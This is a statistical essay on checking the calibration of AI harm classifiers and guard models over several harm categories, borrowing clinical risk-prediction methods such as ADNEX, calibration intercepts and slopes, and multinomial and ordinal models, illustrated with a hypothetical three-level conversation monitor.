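# Checking AI probabilities over several categories of harm with methods from clinical risk prediction

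## Probabilities over kinds and degrees of harm

Clinical risk prediction uses a patient's characteristics and test results to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or a later event. Most clinical models estimate a single probability for an outcome that is either present or absent. Some estimate probabilities for several diagnoses or degrees of severity, and statisticians have developed ways to test and correct those too. Harm classifiers likewise assign probabilities over categories or degrees of harm to an AI system's inputs, outputs or conversations. Few studies have applied the clinical methods to these classifiers, so most claims about how well the methods transfer rest on reasoning rather than published results.

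*Evaluating the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery using the ADNEX model* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2014) presents a clinical model that estimates the probabilities of five tumour types in a woman with a mass on or near the ovary. It uses her age, the blood marker CA-125, the type of hospital and six ultrasound findings. In a worked example, ADNEX gives a 55-year-old woman a 32.4% probability of a benign mass, 37.4% of a borderline tumour, 10.8% of stage I cancer, 8.4% of stage II–IV cancer and 11.0% of a cancer that has spread from another organ. Surgeons need this breakdown because they can treat a borderline tumour less aggressively than an invasive one, and because treatment of a cancer that has spread depends on where it began.

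Suppose that an AI company runs a monitor over conversations with its chatbot. For each conversation, the monitor gives probabilities of no harm, moderate harm and severe harm, such as 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The company checks these probabilities against conversations that human reviewers have sorted into the same three categories. It treats the reviewers' category, called the reference label, as the truth. Of every 1,000 conversations in the validation set, reviewers labeled 800 "no harm", 150 "moderate" and 50 "severe". The monitor and its numbers are hypothetical.

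### Testing a finished model

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a later time or another setting. Riley, Archer and colleagues stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) that the tester applies the model as originally specified, without refitting it. Van Calster and colleagues built ADNEX on 3,506 patients recruited between 1999 and 2007, then tested it on 2,403 patients from 2009 to 2012. The company might build its monitor on conversations from the spring and test it on those from the autumn.

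Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the monitor gives each of 200 conversations a severe-harm probability of about 0.10 and is well calibrated, about 20 of them will be labeled "severe". If only 8 are, the monitor overestimates the probability of severe harm. A single conversation cannot show whether its probability was right because, as Riley and colleagues note, we can observe only whether an event occurred, not an individual's probability. Each category needs its own check, because the same 200 conversations could include about as many severe cases as predicted but far more moderate ones.

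Discrimination is how well predictions separate cases that belong to different categories. The c statistic, also known as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), measures it by comparing pairs of cases, here one severe and one harmless conversation. A validation set of 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are severe and 800 harmless, contains 50 × 800 = 40,000 such pairs. If the monitor gives the severe conversation the higher severe-harm probability in 36,000 of them, its c statistic is 0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. A model can separate harmful cases from harmless ones very well but be mediocre at telling kinds of harm apart. In the later patients, ADNEX scored 0.94 for benign against malignant tumours but 0.71 for stage I cancer against cancer from another organ.

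A monitor can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. A monitor that gave every conversation probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated on this validation set but would have no discrimination. Halving every severe-harm probability and adding the difference to "no harm" would leave the severe-harm ranking unchanged, but a monitor whose predicted probability of severe harm averaged 5% would now average 2.5%.

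Case mix is the distribution of case characteristics and outcomes in the population where a model is used. In the ADNEX data, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 22% to 66% across specialist cancer centres and from 0% to 30% across other hospitals. A similar gap could arise between the monitor's validation set and live traffic if the company had filled the set with suspicious conversations. If severe harm made up 0.5% of live traffic rather than 5%, the constant monitor just described would overstate it tenfold without any change in its output. A monitor that reads the text would adapt to some extent, but only a test could show how much. The review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* recommends comparing case mixes, including the distribution of outcomes, as a first step in any validation.

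### Exclusive, ordered and co-occurring harms

Much of the clinical guidance covers only binary (yes/no) outcomes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), for instance, assesses 32 performance measures, all for outcomes of this kind. With more than two categories, the right methods depend on how the categories relate to each other.

Tumour types in ADNEX are exclusive: each patient's mass gets exactly one final diagnosis, and the five probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call such an outcome nominal when the categories have no natural order. The standard model is multinomial logistic regression, which picks one category as the reference (category 1) and fits an equation for each of the others:

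$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=1)} = \alpha_k + \beta_k^{T}X$$

Here $X$ contains the predictors, $\beta_k$ contains their weights for category $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is a constant. The left-hand side, called the log-ratio, is the logarithm of the ratio of a category's probability to the reference category's probability. With "no harm" as the reference, the monitor's probabilities of 0.70 for no harm, 0.20 for moderate harm and 0.10 for severe harm give log-ratios of log(0.20/0.70) = −1.25 for moderate harm and log(0.10/0.70) = −1.95 for severe harm. Clinical calibration tests for several exclusive categories use these log-ratios.

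An ordinal outcome has mutually exclusive categories with a natural order. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of coronary artery disease in five grades, from no disease to disease in three vessels. Because the categories are ordered, the probabilities can also be read by severity cut-off, as the probability of harm at or above a given level. The monitor's output gives a 0.30 probability of at least moderate harm and 0.10 of at least severe harm. A tester can check calibration for each category or for each cut-off. Edlinger and colleagues think cut-offs may be more sensible for ordered outcomes, depending on the decisions the model supports. Methods for nominal outcomes, which have unordered categories, also fit because the monitor's three levels are exclusive.

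Many moderation tools instead give separate scores for overlapping categories. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, some of which overlap by definition. For example, "harassment/threatening" is harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. A single message can count as harassment, hate and violence, so the scores need not sum to one. The clinical counterpart is a panel of tests for several diseases that one person may have at once. Dudbridge (2020), in *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes*, distinguishes calibration of each outcome from joint calibration, which applies to the whole set of predictions. Joint calibration implies calibration of each outcome, but the reverse need not hold.

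The separate scores also do not determine the probability of a combination of harms. Suppose a classifier gives a message 0.30 for harassment and 0.20 for self-harm, both well calibrated. The probability of at least one of these harms could be anything from 0.30, if self-harm content only ever occurs alongside harassment, to 0.50, if the two never occur together. It would be 0.44 if they were independent. These scores suit the ordinary methods for yes/no outcomes, applied to one harm at a time, rather than multinomial methods, which assume that exactly one category is true.

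The opposite mistake is to run separate yes/no models on mutually exclusive categories. *Comparing methods for risk prediction of multicategory outcomes* (Li, Rysavy and colleagues, 2024) applied such models to 3,927 extremely premature infants with three possible outcomes: death, survival with neurodevelopmental impairment, and survival without it. For about half of the infants, the three probabilities did not sum to 100%, and the totals ranged from 87.7% to 124.0%. Li and colleagues also report that a joint model matched the observed impairment rates more closely. That finding is less certain than the impossible totals, because the joint model's c statistic for impairment was only slightly higher (0.637 against 0.623) and the separate model did slightly better on two of their summary measures of calibration.

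Some tools mix the structures. LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier that the Singapore government uses, covers six harm categories that can occur together, each with two ordered levels. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines the classifier's two outputs per category as the probability of at least level 1 and the probability of level 2. Outputs of 0.30 and 0.10 for hateful content would therefore mean a probability of 0.70 for no hateful content, 0.20 for level 1 and 0.10 for level 2. By the reasoning above, ordinal methods suit each category on its own, but multinomial methods don't suit the six together because more than one can apply at once.

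### From label scores to probabilities

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to judge prompts or responses against a safety policy. Its answer is a written label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the scores $z$ of the permitted label tokens alone and renormalise them:

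$$p(\text{label } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the monitor were a guard model with scores of 4.00 for "none", 2.75 for "moderate" and 2.05 for "severe", the exponentials would be 54.6, 15.6 and 7.8. Dividing each by their sum, 78.0, gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The score differences, −1.25 and −1.95, are the log-ratios from before, so clinical tools that need log-ratios can take a guard model's output directly. (That follows from the algebra. It says nothing about how well the tools perform there.)

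As Liu and colleagues describe, most guard models first decide between safe and unsafe, and name a category only if the answer is unsafe. Getting a full distribution therefore requires multiplying the probability of "unsafe" by the probability of each category given "unsafe". If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30, and "moderate" a probability of two thirds given "unsafe", the probability of moderate harm is 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20.

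Renormalising the label probabilities guarantees only that they sum to one. It also hides how much probability the labels had originally. Raw next-token probabilities of 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001 become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, although the model was 99% likely to write something other than a label. Training choices also affect the output. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which doubling the share of safe examples, from an even balance, made a guard model reclassify some borderline items from unsafe to safe. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before answering were at zero or one, probably because the written reasoning settles the verdict before the model produces the label. Other guard models do much better, and *Safety-Flag* (2026) found large differences in calibration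 between models.

The scores of a moderation service are harder still to interpret, because outsiders cannot see how the provider computes them. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their study for this reason. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as the underlying model changes. The forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes a sentence from earlier documentation that is absent from the current guide: "The scores should not be interpreted as probabilities."

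Designers can choose a definite event for a probability to refer to. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) take a response that a language model has only begun, sample 16 continuations and count how many a judge model rates unsafe. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25, and they train their guard to predict that share. The event is well defined, but it is a judge model's verdict, not an injury to anyone. Similarly, the monitor's 0.10 means at best that reviewers following the company's guidelines would label one in ten such conversations severe. ADNEX has a firmer reference label, because it comes from pathologists who examined the tissue after surgery without knowing the ultrasound results.

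### What counts as one case

Such probabilities have three uses in AI safety: sorting content by harm category, grading the severity of the harm, and assigning a whole AI model to a capability level.

A content classifier can treat a single prompt, a single response or a whole conversation as one case, and the choice changes how often each category of harm occurs. If 1% of messages were severe, independently of one another, 18% of conversations with 20 messages would contain at least one severe message. Clinicians face the same choice when a patient has several tumours. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 external validations, of which 42 counted patients and five counted tumours. Van Calster and colleagues counted each patient once, using her most complex mass. The company could likewise label each conversation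 by its worst message.

Severity grading uses the same units but assigns each an ordered level, and these levels do not always measure the degree of harm. Qwen3Guard labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen Team created the middle label by training one strict and one lenient model and marking the items on which they disagreed. "Controversial" therefore means that the models disagreed about whether the content is harmful, not that the harm is moderate, so the scale differs from the monitor's despite looking similar. The five ordered levels of *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) also come from patterns of agreement among guard models.

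Capability levels are ordered categories that developers use to rate how dangerous a model's abilities are in a domain such as biology or hacking. Each case is an entire AI model in one domain. A company can label thousands of conversations in a week, but even if it released a new model every month, it would have only a dozen cases in each domain after a year, far too few to compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

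### What a safe/unsafe verdict leaves out

Edlinger and colleagues advise against collapsing an ordinal outcome into two categories, because this loses information and merges categories that may need different management. The merged category can also be extremely heterogeneous. In the ADNEX example, leaving out the woman's CA-125 result changes her probability of a borderline tumour from 37.4% to 25.2% and of stage II–IV cancer from 8.4% to 35.8%, so stage II–IV cancer replaces a borderline tumour as the most likely malignancy. A yes/no test would give the same answer both times, because her total risk of malignancy, which rises from 67.6% to 80.8%, is far above the usual 10% cut-off in both cases. Using a cut-off also discards information about how sure the model was. Barreñada and colleagues point out that a misclassified patient with an 11% risk counts as much as one with a 99% risk.

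The same reasoning applies to the monitor. If one conversation has probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 for no harm, moderate harm and severe harm, and another has 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, adding the last two gives both a 0.30 probability of "unsafe". A company that sends a warning for moderate harm and calls in a human reviewer for severe harm should probably treat these conversations differently, but it can't tell them apart from the combined probability.

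The largest Qwen3Guard model has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On the ToxicChat benchmark, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught, is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. The two benchmarks evidently use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and a model with only two labels would have been limited to one threshold chosen in advance.

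There are still practical reasons to use binary verdicts. Liu and colleagues evaluated only safe versus unsafe because guard models and datasets use different harm categories. Tan and colleagues gave LionGuard 2 a separate safe/unsafe output because it improved accuracy and developers often want a single flag. However, this output contradicts the category outputs in about 4% of examples. The invented monitor avoids such contradictions by adding its moderate and severe probabilities when someone needs one number.

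## Calibration intercepts and slopes for several categories

### Four grades of calibration

Predictions can be right on average but wrong for high-risk and low-risk cases taken separately. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four grades of calibration for yes/no outcomes. Each grade implies all the weaker ones.

| Grade | What must hold | Data needed |
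|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted probability equals the observed frequency | Enough cases to estimate one frequency |
| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the calibration slope is 1 | At least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without |
| Moderate | Among cases with the same predicted probability, the outcome occurs with that frequency | At least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without |
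| Strong | Predictions match observed frequencies for every combination of predictor values | Many cases for every combination |

With 150 moderate and 50 severe cases, the monitor's validation set is large enough for a rough check of mean calibration. A severe-harm rate of 5% in 1,000 conversations has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%, so an average predicted probability of 2.5% for severe harm would fall well below that range. The set also meets the minimum for estimating an intercept and slope for moderate harm, but not for severe harm. At the same 5% rate, the company would need about 2,000 conversations to get 100 severe cases and about 4,000 to get 200.

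A small sample can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In one simulation by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, a model built on 10,000 patients had a calibration slope of 1.00 in 10,000 new patients. In a sample of 100, the same model's slope was 0.75, which would wrongly suggest that its predictions were too extreme.

Strong calibration is not achievable in practice. The simulated patients had four characteristics with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 10,000 patients for building the model and 10,000 for testing it, predicted and observed frequencies still disagreed for many combinations. With 10 million patients for each step, they matched almost perfectly. Strong calibration is even harder for a monitor that reads text, because almost every conversation is unique. Each "combination" therefore contains one conversation, and its observed frequency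 is either 0 or 1. The company could compare predictions with labels in broad subgroups, such as languages, but 50 severe cases across ten languages would average only five per language.

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend aiming for moderate calibration. They prove that acting on a moderately calibrated model is, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one, which weak calibration doesn't guarantee. Intercepts and slopes can therefore reveal a problem, but showing that a model is safe to act on also requires a calibration curve.

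### The model for a yes/no outcome

The calibration intercept and slope come from a small regression on the validation data. Take a single yes/no outcome, such as severe harm, and let $p$ be its predicted probability. If the predictions were perfectly calibrated, the predicted and observed log-odds would agree: $\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \text{logit}(p)$, where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. To measure departures from this ideal, the tester lets the predicted log-odds be off by a constant and by a factor:

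$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + b\cdot\text{logit}(p)$$

Log-odds are convenient here because adding to them or multiplying them never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. According to the documentation of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, this equation applies to predicted probabilities from any kind of model. A tester therefore needs only the monitor's outputs and the reference labels.

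The calibration slope is $b$. Suppose $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0$. A prediction of 0.90 has odds of 9, and halving the log-odds gives odds of 3, or an observed frequency of 0.75. A prediction of 0.10 likewise corresponds to a frequency of 0.25. These predictions are too extreme, meaning that high probabilities are too high and low ones are too low. With a slope above 1, the predictions are not extreme enough.

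The calibration intercept needs a second fit, with the slope held at 1:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + \text{logit}(p)$$

This version multiplies all the predicted odds by the same number, $e^a$. Fitting sets the intercept $a$ so that the average corrected probability equals the observed frequency. The intercept is therefore 0 when the average prediction was already right, positive when the predictions are too low on average, and negative when they are too high.

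The intercept from the first equation can suggest overestimation even when the average prediction is correct. Suppose the monitor gives half of the 1,000 conversations a 1% probability of severe harm and the other half 9%. Reviewers label 15 conversations in the low group as severe (3%) and 35 in the high group (7%), so the predicted and observed rates both average 5%. The first equation gives $b = 0.39$, which correctly indicates that the predictions are too extreme, but its intercept of $a = -1.68$ would suggest large overestimation. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is 0, which correctly indicates that the predictions are neither too high nor too low on average.

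The calibration intercept and slope both need confidence intervals. In an example from the CalibrationCurves documentation, a model has an intercept of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.44) and a slope of 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) on test data. On average, the model's odds are too low by a factor of about 1.25, and its predictions are somewhat too extreme, even though the training and test data come from the same simulated process.

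A guard model whose scores are almost all 0 or 1, like the one that reasons before answering, is a problem at this step because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. A tester could replace 0 with a small number and 1 with a number just below 1, but the slope would then depend on the replacements. If every score were 0 or 1, replacing them with 0.001 and 0.999 would give log-odds of about ±6.9, while 0.000001 and 0.999999 would give about ±13.8 and about half the slope. For such a model, reporting how often harm occurs at each of the two scores is probably more informative.

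### One category or one cut-off at a time

The simplest extension to several categories treats each category as its own yes/no outcome. Edlinger and colleagues define $Y_k$ as 1 when a case belongs to category $k$ and 0 otherwise, and fit

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_k=1) = a_k + b_k\cdot\text{logit}(p_k)$$

As before, the intercept comes from a fit with the slope held at 1. Three categories give the monitor three intercepts and three slopes.

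For an ordered outcome, the tester can instead use severity cut-offs. The predicted probability of reaching level $k$ is the sum of the probabilities from that level upwards, $v_k = p_k + \dots + p_K$, and the model becomes

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y\ge k) = a_k + b_k\cdot\text{logit}(v_k)$$

An outcome with $K$ levels has $K-1$ cut-offs, so the monitor's three levels give two cut-offs, "at least moderate" (any harm) and "severe". With so few levels, checking calibration by category overlaps heavily with checking it by cut-off. Severe harm is both a category and a cut-off. "No harm" is the complement of "any harm", so it has the same slope and an intercept of the opposite sign. Checking by category adds only a separate check on moderate harm. With five or seven levels, the two approaches would overlap much less.

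Suppose the company tests the monitor on a new batch of 1,000 conversations. The predictions average 10% for moderate harm and 5% for severe harm, but reviewers label 5% of the conversations moderate and 10% severe. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (Gehringer, Martin and colleagues, 2023) suggests checking mean calibration by dividing the observed number of cases in each category by the expected number. A ratio below 1 indicates overestimation.

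| Outcome | Predicted | Observed | Observed/expected | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 85% | 85% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Moderate harm | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Severe harm | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Any harm | 15% | 15% | 1.0 | 0 |

(The intercepts assume that every conversation received the same three probabilities. If the predictions varied, the two intercepts of ±0.75 would lie further from zero.)

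At the "any harm" cut-off, the monitor's average predicted probability is 15%, which matches the proportion of conversations that reviewers find harmful. But its average probability of severe harm is 5%, while reviewers find severe harm in 10% of conversations. If the company had hired enough reviewers to handle the predicted 50 severe conversations per 1,000, they would face 100. The problem is checking only one cut-off, since a check at the "severe" cut-off would have revealed the error.

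### The joint model

Separate checks don't show how errors in one category relate to the probabilities of the others. Van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing calibration of multinomial risk prediction models*, proposed a joint model for that purpose. It is a multinomial logistic regression in which the predictors are the model's own log-ratios, $L_j = \log(p_j/p_1)$, with category 1 as the reference:

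$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=1)} = a_k + \sum_{j=2}^{K} b_{kj}L_j \qquad (k=2,\dots,K)$$

There are $K-1$ equations, each with one intercept and $K-1$ slopes, so the model has $K-1$ intercepts and $(K-1)^2$ slopes. With two categories it reduces to the yes/no model. The monitor's three categories require two intercepts and four slopes:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{moderate})}{P(\text{none})} = a_m + b_{mm}L_m + b_{ms}L_s$$

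$$\log\frac{P(\text{severe})}{P(\text{none})} = a_s + b_{sm}L_m + b_{ss}L_s$$

For perfectly calibrated predictions, both intercepts are 0, the "own" slopes $b_{mm}$ and $b_{ss}$ are 1, and the cross-slopes $b_{ms}$ and $b_{sm}$ are 0. A cross-slope measures how much the log-ratio for one harm helps predict the other harm, given the other harm's own log-ratio. Suppose that $b_{ms}$ is 0.3 and that two conversations have the same log-ratio for moderate harm, but the log-ratio for severe harm is 1 higher in the second. The odds of "moderate" against "none" are then $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as high in the second. This could happen if reviewers often chose "moderate" for conversations to which the monitor gave a high probability of severe harm.

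Van Hoorde and colleagues tried the framework on two diagnostic problems. For ovarian tumours, they used 2,037 patients for development and 1,107 for validation. For masses that remained after chemotherapy for testicular cancer, they used 544 and 550. According to an abstract for a talk by Van Hoorde in BIOMED's *Performance of clinical prediction models* (2013), the ovarian model distinguished benign, borderline and invasive tumours. Its development data came from specialist cancer centres and its validation data from public hospitals, so validation tested the model in a different setting. Van Hoorde and colleagues conclude that the yes/no tools extend to several categories, and they find calibration plots particularly informative.

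Gehringer and colleagues used the same framework for a model that predicts how patients with rheumatoid arthritis will respond to methotrexate. Its three outcomes are low disease activity after six months, failure to reach it, and stopping the drug because of side effects. For low disease activity versus failure to reach it, the slope fell from 1.01 in the development data to 0.78 in the validation data (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.93), and the intercept rose from 0.00 to 0.53 (0.41 to 0.65). In new patients, the predictions were too extreme, and the odds of low disease activity relative to failure were about 1.7 times what the model predicted.

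A difference in how common the outcomes were has been suggested as a possible cause of the rise in the intercept, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it. The ratio of success to failure went from 46:45 in the development data to 45:40 in the validation data, a change of only 0.10 on the log scale. The validation patients also had more active disease and more disability, so the model may have predicted fewer successes for them when they in fact did about as well as the development patients.

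### Why the reference category matters

Many applications drop the cross-slopes. The 2013 abstract describes a version in which each equation contains only its own log-ratio, and Edlinger and colleagues set the cross-slopes to zero when they calculate the slopes they report from the joint model. This simplification gives each category one intercept and one slope, as in the yes/no case, but Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) point out in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* that the result then depends on the reference category.

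The algebra shows why. Suppose that, with "none" as the reference, the truth happens to need no cross-slopes. Both intercepts are 0, the slope for moderate harm is 0.5 and the slope for severe harm is 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{moderate})}{P(\text{severe})} = 0.5\,L_m - L_s$$

If the tester had chosen "severe" as the reference instead, the predictors would have been $M_m = \log(p_m/p_s)$ and $M_n = \log(p_n/p_s)$, where $p_n$, $p_m$ and $p_s$ are the monitor's probabilities of no harm, moderate harm and severe harm. Because $L_m = M_m - M_n$ and $L_s = -M_n$, the same relationship becomes

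$$\log\frac{P(\text{moderate})}{P(\text{severe})} = 0.5\,M_m + 0.5\,M_n$$

A cross-slope of 0.5 appears even though the monitor and the conversations are the same. If the tester forced it to zero, the model would fit worse and give different probabilities. The full joint model avoids this problem because its cross-slopes are free, so it can fit the relationship with either reference category. The problem also disappears if all the own slopes are equal.

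Intercepts have a milder version of the problem. In the example with the swapped harm rates, again with identical predictions for every conversation, the joint model with "none" as the reference gives intercepts of −0.69 for moderate harm and 0.69 for severe harm. With "severe" as the reference, it gives −0.69 for no harm and −1.39 for moderate harm. Both pairs imply the same corrected probabilities. Intercepts from the joint model compare each category with the reference, so someone who read the −0.69 for no harm on its own would wrongly think that the monitor overestimated the probability of no harm, when the prediction and the observed frequency are both 85%. An intercept from the one-category model describes the category itself.

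It is less clear how much the choice of reference category matters in practice. Gehringer and colleagues say that different reference categories can give slightly different slopes but lead to similar conclusions. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) uses one intercept and one slope per log-ratio, and also reports that the choice had only a small effect. This simplification makes sense for the paper's ten-category image classifier, because the reduced model needs 18 parameters and the full joint model would need 90. For a monitor with three categories, it saves only two parameters, so there is little reason to drop the cross-slopes. A company with many mutually exclusive harm categories could fit the reduced model with two or three different references and check whether its conclusions change.

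The results of Vennos and colleagues also show that machine-learning models can err in either direction. On 2,000 held-out images, the image classifier's nine slopes ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, so every log-ratio was too extreme. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, gave log-ratios that were too moderate when it sorted people into seven weight classes. Its slopes, estimated on 396 people, ranged from 1.72 to 4.70. A harm classifier could have either fault, and its accuracy would not reveal which. The image classifier put 93% of the held-out images in the right category despite its extreme log-ratios.

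Vennos and colleagues also test the hypothesis that every intercept is 0 and every slope is 1 by comparing how well the original and adjusted probabilities fit the labels. They value the test because it gives a clear verdict on a single model, and for the image classifier it rejects good calibration (p < 0.0001). Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues consider confidence intervals far more important than a test, and that advice seems right for harm classifiers. With enough labelled conversations, a test will reject a monitor whose errors are too small to matter, but with 50 severe cases it may miss a serious error. Passing the test also shows only that a model's intercepts and slopes are compatible with weak calibration. Its probabilities could still be wrong in ways that a straight line on the log scale can't capture.

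### Choosing a version for an AI decision

Edlinger and colleagues tie the choice to what happens after the prediction. They prefer calibration by category when each category leads to a different treatment, and say that calibration by cut-off may be preferable when a single decision depends on whether the probability of reaching some level exceeds a threshold. They find both more intuitive than the joint model. (They also warn that slopes tailored to models with one ordered scale can look perfect when the probabilities are wrong.)

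The same reasoning applies to AI systems. If the company responds differently to moderate and severe harm, it needs each probability to be right, so it should check each category. If it instead blocks every conversation with at least a 0.30 probability of any harm, the "any harm" cut-off is the one that matters, because confusing moderate with severe harm would not affect what gets blocked. LionGuard 2's outputs are already probabilities of reaching a level, so a developer who blocks hateful content from level 2 upwards can put the level 2 output directly into the cut-off model.

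The joint model is more useful for finding out why a category check has failed, and for correcting the probabilities afterwards. When statisticians apply it to a standard multinomial regression on the data used to build that regression, it returns intercepts of exactly 0 and slopes of exactly 1, which gives a clean baseline. The simpler checks don't have this property, as Edlinger and colleagues note. This advantage mostly disappears for harm classifiers, because a guard model is not a multinomial regression on a few predictors, so there is no general reason to expect these values even on its own training data.

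The simpler checks also need fewer labelled cases. Gehringer and colleagues found no published rule for how many cases a validation with several categories needs, so they applied the sample-size calculation for yes/no outcomes to each category paired with the reference category and used the larger answer. For the monitor, the larger answer would almost certainly come from severe harm. A company that could label only 100 severe conversations would do better to report one intercept and one slope for severe harm, with their confidence intervals, than to estimate all six parameters of the joint model.

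## Models that assume one ordered scale

Calibration checks apply to probabilities from any model, but some models cannot produce the right probabilities however much data they get. When harm has ordered levels, a designer can assume proportional odds, meaning that each feature of a conversation changes the odds of exceeding a severity cut-off by the same factor at every cut-off. The model then needs many fewer parameters, but if the assumption is wrong, it can badly distort the probabilities of the middle levels.

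### Five regression models

Multinomial logistic regression, the standard model for unordered categories, ignores any order among the categories and gives each one except the reference its own constant and weights.

The cumulative logit model with proportional odds, often simply called "ordinal logistic regression", describes the odds of reaching each level:

$$\log\frac{P(Y\ge k)}{P(Y<k)} = \alpha_k + \beta^{T}X$$

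Here $X$ again contains the predictors. The weights $\beta$ are the same at every cut-off, and only the constant $\alpha_k$ changes.

Suppose the monitor is a cumulative model and gives a conversation probabilities of 0.70 for no harm, 0.20 for moderate harm and 0.10 for severe harm. The odds of any harm are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, and the odds of severe harm are 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. If an insult doubles the odds of any harm, the model must also double the odds of severe harm, so a similar conversation with an insult gets 0.54, 0.28 and 0.18. If insults actually make moderate harm more likely but don't affect the probability of severe harm, the right probabilities would be 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, and the model would overstate the probability of severe harm by 8 percentage points.

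Three other models describe different odds. The table gives the number of parameters, including constants, for $Q$ predictors and $K$ categories.

| Model | Odds it describes | Parameters | With 10 predictors and 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | Each category against the reference category | (Q+1)(K−1) | 44 |
| Cumulative, proportional odds | At or above a level against below it | Q+K−1 | 14 |
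| Adjacent-category, proportional odds | One level against the level just below | Q+K−1 | 14 |
| Continuation-ratio, proportional odds | Going beyond a level against stopping there, among cases that reach it | Q+K−1 | 14 |
| Stereotype | Each category against the reference, with one shared set of weights that a factor stretches or shrinks for each category | Q+2K−3 | 17 |

The cumulative, adjacent-category and continuation-ratio models can also be fitted without assuming proportional odds. Each then needs (Q+1)(K−1) parameters for Q predictors and K categories. Without the assumption, the adjacent-category model is equivalent to multinomial regression, and the cumulative model can produce impossible results, such as a higher probability of severe harm than of any harm.

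Li and colleagues used a continuation-ratio model without proportional odds in their study of premature infants. The model first estimates the probability of death, then the probability of impairment among survivors. Birth at 22–23 weeks rather than 25 multiplied the odds of death by 2.59, but the odds of impairment among survivors by only 1.23. A proportional-odds version would have estimated a single odds ratio for both steps.

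A single scale also caps the probability of every middle category. In the cumulative model, the probability of level $k$ is the gap between two S-shaped curves, $P(Y\ge k)$ and $P(Y\ge k+1)$, which differ only by a horizontal shift. The gap is widest halfway between their midpoints, where it equals $\tanh\left((\alpha_k-\alpha_{k+1})/4\right)$. In the example, the log-odds of any harm and of severe harm are −0.85 and −2.20, and the model keeps them 1.35 apart for every conversation. The monitor could never give moderate harm a probability above tanh(1.35/4) = 0.33, even for a conversation that every reviewer would label "moderate".

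### When the assumption fails

Edlinger and colleagues measured the errors such models make by using simulated data, for which they knew every case's true probabilities. They created 20 scenarios of 200,000 cases each, 11 from a multinomial model and nine from a cumulative model with proportional odds. They fitted a multinomial, a cumulative, an adjacent-category and a stereotype model to each scenario. The cumulative and adjacent-category models assumed proportional odds. With so many cases, chance causes almost none of the error, and the rest comes from the form of the model.

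One multinomial scenario had three equally common categories and four predictors whose averages rose unevenly across them. The first predictor averaged 0.0 in the lowest category, 0.7 in the middle one and 0.8 in the highest, so it separated the lowest from the middle much better than the middle from the highest. The cumulative model's calibration slopes for the three categories were 1.21, 0.75 and 0.86. Its probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 7.5 percentage points, against 0.2 for multinomial regression. Discrimination barely differed, with an average c statistic of 0.738 for the cumulative model and 0.741 for multinomial regression. A company that compared two monitors only by how well they ranked conversations would miss such errors in the probabilities.

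The worst slope came from a scenario with four categories that made up 45%, 30%, 20% and 5% of cases. The cumulative model's slope for the second category was −0.08, so cases with a higher predicted probability of that category belonged to it slightly less often. This is probably because the cumulative model uses the same weight for a predictor at every cut-off. In the multinomial model, the first predictor had a fitted weight of 0.00 for the second category against the lowest, but 0.59 and 0.61 for the third and fourth. Its single weight in the cumulative model was 0.36. A high value therefore raised the predicted probability that a case was above the lowest category, even though the value had no bearing on whether the case was in the first or the second.

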